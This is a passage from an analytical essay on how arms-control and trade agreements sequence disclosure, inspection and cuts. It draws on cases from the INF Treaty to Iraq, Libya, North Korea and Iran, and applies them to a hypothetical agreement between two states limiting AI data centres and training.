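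Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, had studied this kind of problem at RAND a year earlier. In Dresher's model, an inspector can examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic signals, within a fixed period. The inspector has to ration these inspections, because once they run out, a violator can test without risk of inspection until the period ends.

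A simple calculation shows what the four extra inspections might have been worth. Suppose that 60 tremors a year look suspicious, that a country that cheats needs five tests to develop a weapon, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site when they visit one.

| Suspicious tremors a year, including the five tests | Chance of catching the cheat with three inspections | With seven inspections |
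|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23% | 47% |
| 20 | 60% | 92% |

With these invented numbers, reducing ambiguous tremors from 60 to 20 raises the chance of detection with three inspections above what seven would have achieved before. This suggests that better seismographs could have improved detection more than four extra inspections would have. Better seismographs on foreign soil also reveal nothing about the country they monitor except its explosions and earthquakes.

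The two governments did not agree on the number. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations from outside, but still allowed underground tests. They removed the part of the agreement that needed inspection instead of finding an order of steps in which both could accept it. As a result, both went on testing underground for almost three decades. A group of scientific experts later spent two decades developing ways to monitor a complete ban, and Daley cites their work as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement.

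### Wiesner's curve and Sohn's zones

The engineer Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, and the Harvard law professor Louis Sohn looked for a middle course between inspecting everything and inspecting only the weapons being destroyed. Both contributed to a 1960 arms control issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Wiesner is remembered for a curve relating the amount of inspection to the depth of disarmament, and Sohn for a plan to open one part of a country at a time to inspectors.

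On Wiesner's curve, the amount of inspection needed rises as the number of weapons falls. If each side has 1,000 missiles, a state that hides 50 more gains a 5% advantage, which hardly matters. If each is supposed to have 50, the same hidden missiles double its force. If each is supposed to have none, they could decide a war. A treaty can therefore begin with light inspection and add more as the cuts deepen. This comes close to what Khrushchev asked for, and it delays the most revealing inspections until the other side has few weapons left to exploit what it learns.

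A state could hide 50 missiles in the first year, when nobody is looking hard, and keep them until the end, when they would matter most. Inspectors would then have to find missiles that had left the factory years before, with no early count to check them against. If they failed, the state would have 50 missiles that its rival did not know about, and would know where all of its rival's last 50 were.

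Sohn's plan deals better with the early lie. Each side divides its territory into zones and declares how many weapons are in each, without saying where. The two sides then choose a zone by lot, or each picks one of the other's. Once a zone is chosen, its owner reveals exactly where the weapons in it are, and inspectors search it thoroughly. The zone stays open to inspectors while the parties make their next cut and choose another zone. The United States included a version of this plan in the draft disarmament treaty it published in April 1962.

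With ten zones and one opened in each round, three rounds expose 30% of the country. A rival planning an attack would learn nothing new about the other 70%, including the location of any missiles there that could strike back. Each side still gets some evidence about the other's whole country, because any zone might have been chosen. A state that has hidden weapons in three zones runs a 30% risk that one of those zones will be opened in the first round. The risk that at least one will have been opened rises to 53% after two rounds and 71% after three.

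A state that cheated carefully would put everything in one zone, which reduces these figures to 10%, 20% and 30%. It might also move weapons out of a zone just before the draw, or into one that inspectors had already searched, so the plan needs some control over traffic between zones. Missiles on trucks and aircraft make that hard. Still, the plan answers both Zorin's objection and Stevenson's, since inspectors check the weapons that a state keeps but see only a fraction of them at any moment. No major arms control treaty has used the plan, which resembles an alternating order of disclosures and limits.

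### The schedules that states accepted

The treaties that introduced intrusive inspection put disclosure first. Three of them set out detailed timetables: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| | Disclosure | Inspection | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **INF Treaty**, signed 1987, in force June 1988 | Numbers and locations of all covered missiles, at signature; updated within 30 days of entry into force | Baseline inspections of declared sites, 30 to 90 days after entry into force | Shorter-range missiles destroyed within 18 months, the rest within three years |
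| **START**, signed 1991, in force December 1994 | Numbers and locations of long-range missiles and bombers, at signature | Baseline inspections in the first year | At most 9,150 warheads each after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention**, signed 1993, in force April 1997 | Amounts and locations of all chemical weapons, within 30 days | Access for inspectors immediately after the declaration | 1% of the most dangerous stocks destroyed after three years, 20% after five, 45% after seven, all after ten |

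The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors first visited the declared bases to confirm the starting numbers, and then watched the destruction. After 29 months, neither side was allowed deployed intermediate-range missiles with more than 180 warheads in total, so the two were at the same low level before the final step to zero. By the 1991 deadline they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Inspections continued for another ten years, and the quota fell from 20 a year to 15 and then 10. Each side also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories.

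A complete ban made the old argument about retained weapons easier to settle. After the deadline, a single missile of the forbidden type was a violation anywhere, and inspectors had no legal ones left to count. START could not avoid the problem, because each side kept thousands of warheads. Its inspectors went to bases and checked the number of warheads on missiles that were ready for use. McCloy had asked for this kind of check 30 years earlier, and Zorin had refused. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design. Up to seven times a year, either side could ask the other to display the truck-mounted missiles at a base in the open so that satellites could count them.

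The Chemical Weapons Convention says the order of destruction should take account of each state's interest in "undiminished security during the destruction period" and build confidence early on. Because the targets are percentages, a state with a larger stock has to destroy more in each phase, and the stocks approach zero together. This idea goes back to the 1961 principle that no state should gain an advantage at any stage. States had three years to destroy the first 1%, which tested the equipment and the inspectors while states gave up almost none of their weapons. The schedule left more than half of the destruction to the last three years.

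Each of these treaties required a complete declaration at or near the start, followed by years of cuts, rather than alternating disclosures with limits. In a simple model, this order fails if what a party learns is worth more to it than staying in the agreement. The order did not fail here, because the information was worth little. The INF missiles carried only a few per cent of the two countries' nuclear warheads, so a list of their bases did not help either side to win a war. Both sides still had long-range missiles on land and at sea, outside the treaty. START revealed the location of many long-range missiles, but satellites had already photographed the silos, and submarines on patrol stayed hidden.

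Limiting the subject of a treaty can therefore serve the same purpose as limiting the number of zones. The series of treaties can also be read as following an alternating order, though no single treaty contained one. A 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers and relied on satellites alone for verification. The INF Treaty introduced inspections for one small class of weapons, and START then applied similar methods to the weapons that mattered most. Nobody had planned the series, and either side could have stopped after any treaty and lost little.

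### Satellites, parity and politics

The schedules alone cannot explain why these treaties succeeded. American governments had been proposing declarations and inspections followed by staged cuts since the 1940s, and other conditions had changed by the time these treaties succeeded.

Egel and Vaynman (2021) point to two of these in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. In the 1970s, satellites allowed the superpowers to check some limits without inspectors, which fits Coe and Vaynman's view that Cold War agreements covered whatever outsiders could see. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders changed their minds about how much secrecy they needed. Earlier leaders had feared an American attack and worried that openness would make their own citizens doubt the Soviet system. Mikhail Gorbachev's government was less worried about both. Joint experiments on measuring nuclear tests also changed what each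 side thought it needed to see.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not need good relations or a clean record of compliance to agree on the INF Treaty. Egel and Vaynman note that the two countries negotiated it in a tense period, while the Soviet Union was violating earlier agreements with a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk and a new missile. The Soviet Union did not admit the radar violation until 1989.

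Rough nuclear parity, which came around 1970, probably also helped. In 1946 the Americans had bombs to give up and the Soviets had secrets, so one side had to go first. Once both had large arsenals, secrets and satellites, they could exchange lists on the same day and send inspectors in the same month, which ended much of the argument about who should go first.

The history of the chemical schedule suggests that its percentages were not what kept the two countries destroying their weapons. The United States reached 20% in 2001. Russia, short of money, reached 1% only in 2003, three years late. If the United States had depended on the schedule to protect its security, it should have stopped and waited for Russia. It continued because Congress had decided in 1985, before the convention existed, that most of the stockpile must be destroyed, and because it had nuclear weapons to deter a chemical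 attack. Both countries missed the ten-year deadline and its five-year extension. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

Schedule design had a narrower effect in the INF Treaty. Putting the baseline count before the destruction made it much harder for either side to hide missiles behind a false starting figure, and equal interim ceilings meant that neither side had to make the last cut from a weaker position. Such details can matter a great deal to governments that already want an agreement and worry about being cheated, but they do little for governments that do not want one. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two kinds of government apart. In a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Allan Krass describes the suspicion that some claims that a ban is unverifiable are a cover for opposition to the agreement itself, but he finds genuine concerns about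 verification in most arms control proposals.

A and B would start with some of the same advantages, since both have satellites and neither has a monopoly on advanced AI, but they would find it harder to copy the narrow scope that made full disclosure safe. An INF party that had shown all its medium-range missiles could still rely on its long-range ones. If an AI agreement covered every large data centre, a party that had declared all of its own would have no comparably important computing power outside the agreement. It would have to rely on something other than AI to deter its rival from using the list.

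## What happened to states that disclosed or disarmed early

Weaker states have no reserve like the long-range missiles that the INF parties kept. North Korean and Iranian officials who refuse to disclose or disarm first often point to governments that let inspectors in or gave up weapons programmes and were later bombed by foreign powers. Iraq is the only one of these cases with good evidence that an adversary exploited the inspections.

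### Iraq: inspectors and spies

United Nations Security Council Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms after the 1991 Gulf War, required Iraq to disclose its weapons and disarm before other states would lift their embargo on its oil. Iraq had 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A UN commission, UNSCOM, would then inspect and destroy them, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, dealt with the nuclear programme.

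Iraq lied at the first step, leaving its biological weapons and most of its nuclear programme out of its declarations. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had hidden, with no inspectors present and few records. When it admitted this in 1992, inspectors had no reliable way to tell what it had destroyed from what it still had. They learned of more hidden work after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, according to Coe and Vaynman, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

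Inspectors who looked hard enough for weapons would also learn how to reach Saddam. His palaces were big enough to hide a weapons programme, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes, also ran his personal security. At the time, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places where he lived or that were tied to his security.

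In December 1998 UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq was still not cooperating. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed about 100 targets over four days. In the Washington Post a month later, the military analyst William Arkin counted 49 targets that belonged to the regime, such as palaces, secret police and guard units, and only 13 connected with chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Arkin believed that the planners had drawn heavily on intelligence from UNSCOM. That is plausible, but no public record shows which targets came from the inspections, and the United States also had intelligence from satellites, intercepted messages and defectors.

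Iraq had little to gain from honesty because it had good reason to think that the embargo would continue after the last step, when it was supposed to end. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to support Saddam Hussein's removal.

American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. By 2002 the intelligence agencies believed that Iraq still had active programmes. They based this almost entirely on presumption, since they expected a country so skilled at concealment to leave little evidence. Inspectors returned that November, and Iraq was destroying missiles under their supervision in the weeks before the invasion of March 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off between transparency and security,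 Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the war would not have happened. This seems too confident, because Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might be armed, and governments that wanted him gone might have found another reason to invade. Coe and Vaynman, however, believe that investigators made too much of the Iran motive.

### Libya gives everything up at once

Libya had no detailed schedule to follow. After nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. British and American experts had already visited some of the sites. By the end of January 2004, American aircraft had carried away bomb designs and about 25 tonnes of equipment. The rewards took longer, with the United States lifting most of its sanctions during 2004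 and restoring full diplomatic relations in 2006.

Western governments used what they learned mainly against Libya's suppliers. The documents helped expose the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold Libya centrifuges and a bomb design.

In February 2011, Libyans rose against Gaddafi. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, Western aircraft began bombing his troops in March, and rebels killed him in October. No public evidence links the air campaign to Libya's 2003 disclosures. The strikes mostly hit air defences, tanks and command posts, which the deal had not covered.

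Keeping the nuclear programme might not have saved Gaddafi. Most of the centrifuge equipment was still in crates in 2003, so Libya could easily have had no bomb by 2011. It did still have chemical weapons that year, and they did not prevent the foreign air strikes. Libya had destroyed only about half of its declared mustard gas when the uprising began, and the new government later found shells that Gaddafi had never declared.

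Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick to leave the country defenceless before an attack. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and handing it to the West. Both governments already wanted to keep their own programmes, so their remarks do not prove that Libya's experience changed their minds. But they had a point about the order of steps, because Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme within months in return for better relations and had nothing left to withhold when those relations collapsed.

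### North Korea and the list of sites

North Korea's experience in 1992 shows how much a declaration can reveal. The country told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's samples indicated several operations, which meant that there might be more plutonium. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

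In 2007 North Korea and five other countries agreed on a series of small steps under the principle of "action for action". North Korea would shut down and then disable its plutonium plants at Yongbyon, and declare all its nuclear programmes by the end of the year. In return it would get fuel oil, and the United States would take it off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The parties did not agree on how to check the declaration.

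North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of operating records in May 2008 and submitted its nuclear declaration in June, almost six months late. It declared just under 40 kilograms of plutonium, but addressed uranium enrichment only by acknowledging American concerns in a separate document. According to press reports, American analysts found traces of highly enriched uranium on the pages of the records. If so, North Korea had revealed something it left out of its declaration.

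The United States now asked for access to any suspicious site and the right to take samples. North Korea objected that it had not agreed to this, and began to restore its plants. In October the United States took North Korea off the terrorism list after what American officials described as a spoken agreement on sampling. North Korea denied agreeing to it, and talks on a written protocol failed in December. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009 and tested a bomb in May. The American suspicion turned out to be right. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

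In 2018 the United States and North Korea could not agree on when North Korea should declare its nuclear program. After President Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore that June, American negotiators pressed for a list of nuclear sites. Kim reportedly replied that this would give the United States a list of targets. By January 2019 the American envoy, Stephen Biegun, was asking only that a complete declaration come before the process ended. At the Hanoi summit a month later, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon in return for relief from the most damaging UN sanctions. Trump wanted other sites included, and said afterwards that the North Koreans had seemed surprised by how much the Americans knew.

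The United States could already have named some targets without Kim's help. A list from him would still have been useful to an attacker, because it would have shown which American guesses were right and which targets the Americans had missed. A list of state A's data centres would also be useful to an attacker, even if state B has photographed most of them.

### Iran and the charge against the inspectors

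The 2015 nuclear deal required Iran to limit its nuclear program before it received sanctions relief. Iran moved about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken these steps, and the other parties lifted their main nuclear sanctions the same day. The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran could also reverse most of its steps, and began to do so a year later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

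On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, striking three nuclear facilities, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

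Iran International's *Iran accuses IAEA chief of enabling strikes on nuclear sites* (2025) reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the conduct of the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had helped bring about the board's resolution, and so the strikes. The resolution gave Israel a useful argument, but Israel can hardly have planned the campaign overnight. *Operation Narnia*, an account of the plan by the Israeli news site Ynet, describes an earlier motive. By the spring of 2025, Israeli analysts were no longer confident they would notice in time if Khamenei secretly ordered a bomb.

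The more serious accusation is that the IAEA gave Iran's enemies secret information. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said that the first site struck was a plant making fuel plates for a research reactor in Tehran, and that only the IAEA had information about its location (Iran International, *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility*, 2025). A year later, he was still accusing Grossi of passing information to enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that Grossi has called such accusations lies and said the bombed sites were well known.

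Iran has published nothing that proves a leak. A reactor fuel plant was among four buildings damaged at the Isfahan complex on the first day, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (3)* (2025), but the agency's public reports had mentioned a fuel plate plant there for years. The bombers also hit two centrifuge workshops that the IAEA had monitored under the 2015 deal. Inspected sites did become targets, but this is to be expected because centrifuges interest both inspectors and attackers. Israel also had other sources. Its agents had stolen part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, and The Jerusalem Post notes that this material gave the IAEA much of what it knew.

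Confidential papers can get out of the agency. Four days before the strikes, Grossi accused Iran of obtaining and analysing secret IAEA documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). But an attacker could learn much without a leak. The United States sits on the board that receives the agency's reports on Iran, and the agency later makes many of them public. The June 2026 report names the tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium and mentions regular traffic at its entrance.

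### Inspection after the bombing

The strikes made the inspectors' earlier work much less useful. The IAEA noted at the time that inspectors had checked the 60% uranium a few days before the bombing, but Iran could have moved it since. In September 2025 Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Inspectors went back to many of the undamaged facilities, Grossi told the board (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the board asked for a report on Iran's uranium, including its locations, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

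Inspectors need to know where a state keeps its uranium, but the same information would help an attacker bomb it. In February 2026, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its essential security. Iran could fear another attack, or it could be keeping the uranium for a bomb, and its refusal would look the same in either case.

The fear was reasonable. The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with Grossi advising on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. AFP's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog* notes that the 2025 attacks also came during nuclear negotiations.

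The next agreement, a memorandum to end the war that the two countries signed in June 2026, left the order of steps unsettled. The draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and waived American sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The parties left the future of the nuclear programme to a second phase of talks, according to Reuters' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026). Haberler's *İran'dan UAEA'nın nükleer tesis denetimi açıklamasına yalanlama* (2026) reports that within days an Iranian deputy foreign minister denied that inspectors would soon visit the bombed sites and said they could come only once sanctions were lifted. The memorandum's 60-day deadline passed in August without a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's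 60-day deadline expires*. Later that month Eslami set another condition, a protocol for inspecting sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

Inspection had almost stopped by late November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi told the board the only visits in the previous quarter were to the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The agency still does not know the exact location of the plant that Iran declared in June 2025, or whether it contains nuclear material. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry ruled out better cooperation under present conditions. The headline of ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes*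 (2026) gives Iran's position on 30 November.

### South Africa dismantles first and discloses later

South Africa avoided the danger of exposing its bombs by dismantling them before it told anyone. President F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to the programme in early 1990. Workers took apart six finished bombs and an incomplete seventh, and melted down the uranium. In July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that autumn it declared its nuclear material to the IAEA without mentioning that some of it had come from bombs. De Klerk revealed the programme to parliament only in March 1993, after officials had destroyed most of the technical documents.

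The inspectors had never seen South Africa's bombs, so they had to use the remaining records to work out whether any uranium was missing. They estimated the enrichment plant's output from years of operating logs and compared it with what was in storage. Even with good records, such estimates are uncertain. If a plant has made 1,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and the estimate could be off by 3%, inspectors cannot rule out that 30 kilograms are missing. That could be enough for a bomb, since the agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark. The inspectors found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back, but this did not prove that it hadn't.

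Iraq had also destroyed weapons in secret and admitted it later, but inspectors were less willing to trust it than South Africa. South Africa had kept the production logs, let inspectors go wherever they asked and answered their questions. Iraq had few records of the destruction, had already lied several times and went on hiding things. South Africa was also lucky in its timing, because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and no hostile power was waiting to use a gap in the accounts as a reason for war.

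Destroying first and disclosing later suits a state that has decided to disarm regardless of what others do. It would suit A and B less well, because each wants evidence of the other's cuts before making its own. If B crushed its chips in private and disclosed this afterwards, A would have to estimate how many B had owned from sales records and electricity bills.

### A missing inventory in Northern Ireland

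On 21 October 2003 politicians in Northern Ireland tried to carry out a whole staged agreement in one day. The province's power-sharing government had been suspended for a year, partly because the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had not fully disarmed. Under the plan, the British government would announce an election in the morning. Gerry Adams, the leader of the IRA's political ally Sinn Féin, would commit to peaceful means, and the IRA would endorse this and put more weapons beyond use. John de Chastelain, the Canadian general in charge of verifying disarmament, would confirm that the IRA had done so. David Trimble, the leader of the largest unionist party, would then say his party was ready to share power again.

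The sequence went to plan until General de Chastelain reported on the IRA's disarmament. He had watched the IRA dispose of automatic weapons, explosives and other arms, and said it had disposed of more than on previous occasions. But he could not say how many arms there were or what share of the IRA's arsenal they made up, because the IRA had insisted on confidentiality. Trimble stopped the sequence that afternoon. The British government had already announced the election and went ahead with it in November. Trimble's party lost its place as the largest unionist party to rivals who opposed the deal.

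The IRA probably kept the details secret more to avoid any appearance of surrender than to protect its remaining weapons. De Chastelain was the kind of third party that can check everything and report only whether a side has complied. Such a report might have satisfied the British and Irish governments, but Trimble had to convince voters, who wanted to know what the IRA had given up. The parties had agreed on the order of the announcements but not on how much de Chastelain could say.

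A later attempt failed in December 2004, when unionists demanded photographs and the IRA refused. In September 2005 the IRA finished disarming in front of de Chastelain's commission and two clergymen, again without a public inventory. Power-sharing returned in 2007, so a public inventory had not been essential, but building enough confidence without one took almost four more years.

### Disclosure, weakness or hostility

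The table compares the attacks that governments most often cite as warnings against early disclosure or disarmament.

| | Did the attackers use what the state had revealed? | What had the state given up? | Reason the attackers gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Iraq, 1998** | Probably, though the evidence is indirect | Nearly all its prohibited weapons | Obstruction of inspectors |
| **Iraq, 2003** | Not shown | The same weapons | Weapons that it no longer had |
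| **Libya, 2011** | No sign of it | Its nuclear programme and about half its declared mustard gas | Attacks on civilians |
| **Iran, 2025** | Alleged but not proved | Little, since it had reversed most of its limits | Fear that it would build a bomb |

If exposed weakness had caused these attacks, the attackers would have known that their targets were disarmed. But the American government invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Iraq might have been safer if it could have proved that it had none. Israel attacked Iran when it could see less of Iran's nuclear program than before, since Iran had sharply reduced inspectors' access in 2021. Nobody bombed Iran's enrichment plants while it kept to the deal.

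None of these states could threaten its attackers with unacceptable losses, even before it disclosed anything. North Korea was in a stronger position. It had not yet tested a bomb in 1994, when the United States considered bombing Yongbyon, but its artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in and around Seoul. The four attacks fit the explanation that strong, hostile powers strike states that cannot hit back hard. If so, disclosure could help the attacker choose its targets, as it probably did in Iraq, but it would matter less to the decision to attack.

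By disarming early, Gaddafi may still have given up a chance at a bomb. If Libya had kept its programme, it might have had one by 2011, or other states might have attacked it sooner. Nobody can tell from a single case which would have happened.

Famous failures are also a poor sample. Inspectors rarely demand much of states that nobody suspects, so the most heavily inspected states tend to be those with powerful enemies. Suppose 20 of 100 states have such an enemy and face a 30% chance of attack, while the other 80 face a 2% chance. Inspectors visit 15 states from the first group and 5 from the second. On average, 23% of the inspected states will suffer an attack, compared with 4% of the rest, even though inspection has no effect in this example.

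The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a less selective list of cases, because every member with a stockpile had to declare it. Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States did so. Iraq declared its old stocks only in 2009, long after the invasion. Western governments later bombed Libya and Syria, both of which had hidden some of their chemical weapons. The United States and its allies struck Syria in 2017 and 2018 over new chemical attacks, and one target was a research centre that international inspectors had visited, so inspection and targeting may have overlapped there too. There is no sign that declaring a stockpile led to an attack on any of the other five states. People often mention that Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil and was later invaded by Russia, but rarely that Kazakhstan gave up about 1,400 warheads and has not been invaded.

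Eight states are too few to measure the risk, and most of them had little to fear from their neighbours when they declared. A and B would be rivals from the start, but both would keep their nuclear weapons, so an open attack on A's data centres would be far more dangerous for B than the bombing of Isfahan was for Israel. B might find sabotage or theft more tempting, because A would have trouble proving who was responsible.

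## Staged trade deals

Governments also carry out trade deals in stages, although a party that feels cheated can reverse most of its concessions. It can raise a tariff, or tax on imports, again within days, so Lockwood and Thomas's explanation of gradual disarmament does not apply to tariff cuts. Economists have instead studied how tariff cuts affect workers and firms, because a government cannot reverse those effects by signing an order.

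### How one tariff cut prepares the next

Mussa (1984), in *The Adjustment Process and the Timing of Trade Liberalization*, found that workers' and factories' need for time to adjust is not enough to justify cutting tariffs gradually. If people can see how prices will change, they will weigh the cost of moving against the benefit and move at the right speed without help. If something distorts their decisions, the government may have reason to cut tariffs gradually, but some distortions are reasons to speed up adjustment.

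Three models from the 1990s start from the premise that trade deals are hard to enforce. A large country can gain from a tariff at other countries' expense, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its customers. Two large countries can therefore sustain a low tariff only if neither would gain by cheating. A first tariff cut can change their economies in ways that make an even lower tariff sustainable.

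In *A theory of gradual trade liberalization* (Staiger 1995), the change is that workers lose skills. The table gives a simplified version with invented numbers. Two countries start with tariffs of 30% on each other's steel. A country that cheats raises its tariff back to 30% and gains until the other country responds and the agreement ends. The gain is proportional to the number of experienced steelworkers who could go back to the mills.

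| Agreed tariff | Loss when the agreement ends | Gain from cheating if all steelworkers still have their skills | If two thirds do | If one third do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **10%** | 8 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| **0%** | 9 | 24 | 16 | 8 |

At the start, only the 20% tariff holds, because a country that cheats on it gains 3 and loses 5. After the cut to 20%, imports rise, some mills close, and a third of the steelworkers move to other industries, where they lose their skills. A country that cheats on a 10% tariff would now gain 6 instead of 9 and lose 8, so the countries can make the second cut. Once another third of the workers have left, free trade holds too. If the countries had gone straight to zero, each could have gained 24 and lost 9 by cheating, and the deal would have collapsed before any workers lost their skills.

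In *Growth, Specialization, and Trade Liberalization* (Devereux, 1997), the penalty grows instead. Exporters improve with practice, so each country specialises further as trade expands, and a tariff war does it more harm. *Adjustment costs and gradual trade liberalization* (Furusawa and Lai, 1999) assumes that every worker who changes sector pays a fixed cost. Workers who have left a protected industry would have to pay again to return, which makes restoring the tariff less attractive.

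In these models, each government keeps its power to retaliate while its reasons to cheat get weaker, whereas disarmament can weaken both. A cap on AI training might fall between these two cases. If the engineers who ran the largest training runs moved to other work, B would gain less by breaking the cap, but A would also take longer to restart its own training in retaliation.

### When the first step weakens one side

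The same kind of lasting change can hurt a country that makes it before the terms are final. McLaren (1997), in *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade*, studies a small country whose firms expect a trade deal with a large neighbour. The firms specialise in what the neighbour will buy, making investments they cannot easily reverse. By the time the governments negotiate, the small country badly needs the deal, so the neighbour can demand more concessions in return.

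Suppose that without a deal the small country would get 7 and the large one 10. A deal would give them 20 in total, and they would split the extra 3 equally, so the small country would end up with 8.5. Suppose instead that the small country's firms specialise before the negotiations. A deal is then worth slightly more, 21, but without one the small country would get only 1. The deal now adds 10, which they again split equally, so the small country gets 6 and the large one 15. The small country would have done better if nobody had expected a deal, because it would have got 7. Its firms specialise anyway, because each one gains by doing so and is too small to affect the negotiations.

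Chisik (1998), in *Gradualism in Free Trade Agreements*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion from similar sunk costs. As countries specialise, the penalty for a later breach rises, so cooperation starts slowly and then deepens.

Whether an early step makes later ones easier depends mostly on which side comes to depend on the agreement, and when. If both sides come to need it more, both lose more by leaving and can risk going further. If only one does, the other can demand better terms at the next stage. Settling the later terms before anyone invests would protect the weaker side, but only if the stronger side cannot reopen them.

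### Phase One

On 15 January 2020, the United States and China signed a trade agreement known as Phase One. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels, with $76.7 billion of the increase in 2020 and $123.3 billion in 2021. The United States halved a 15% tariff on one group of Chinese goods and suspended a planned tariff on another. It left most of its other tariffs on Chinese goods for a second phase.

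Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, found that China had bought none of the extra $200 billion. The Wire China's *Bury the U.S.-China Trade Agreement* (2022) puts total purchases at $288.8 billion out of a promised $502.4 billion, or 57%. According to the Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), China promised more than $535 billion and fell short by more than $217 billion, a similar proportion.

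Bown considered the target unrealistic from the start. In the Diplomat interview *Chad Bown* (2022), he also pointed to the pandemic, which kept Chinese tourists away, and to the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX, which had stopped aircraft sales before the signing. But the order of steps probably made the first phase harder to complete, because the two governments left most tariffs for the second. China's retaliatory tariffs were still in place, and Bown says in Michigan Public's *China promised Trump a better deal for America; it didn't actually deliver* (2022) that they discouraged private Chinese companies from buying American goods.

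There was no second phase. Trump had said in January 2020 that talks on it could start right away, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Trump sour on next trade phase*. By July, he was blaming China's handling of the coronavirus for severe damage to the relationship and had put the idea aside, according to The Hindu's *Trump says he is not thinking about a 'Phase 2' U.S.-China trade*. In January 2022, President Biden said he would like to lift some tariffs but could not yet, because China was behind on its purchases. American tariffs still covered about two thirds of imports from China, mostly at 25%.

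Phase One did little to make a further step easier to enforce, because large soybean purchases do not retrain workers or close mills. The purchase targets also had a known end date, and China faced little penalty for missing them beyond existing tariffs. The United States did not open a formal investigation into the shortfall until October 2025, almost four years after the targets expired. Still, neither side imposed new tariffs in 2020 or 2021, which Bown thought was probably the deal's biggest benefit.

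### A truce in short instalments

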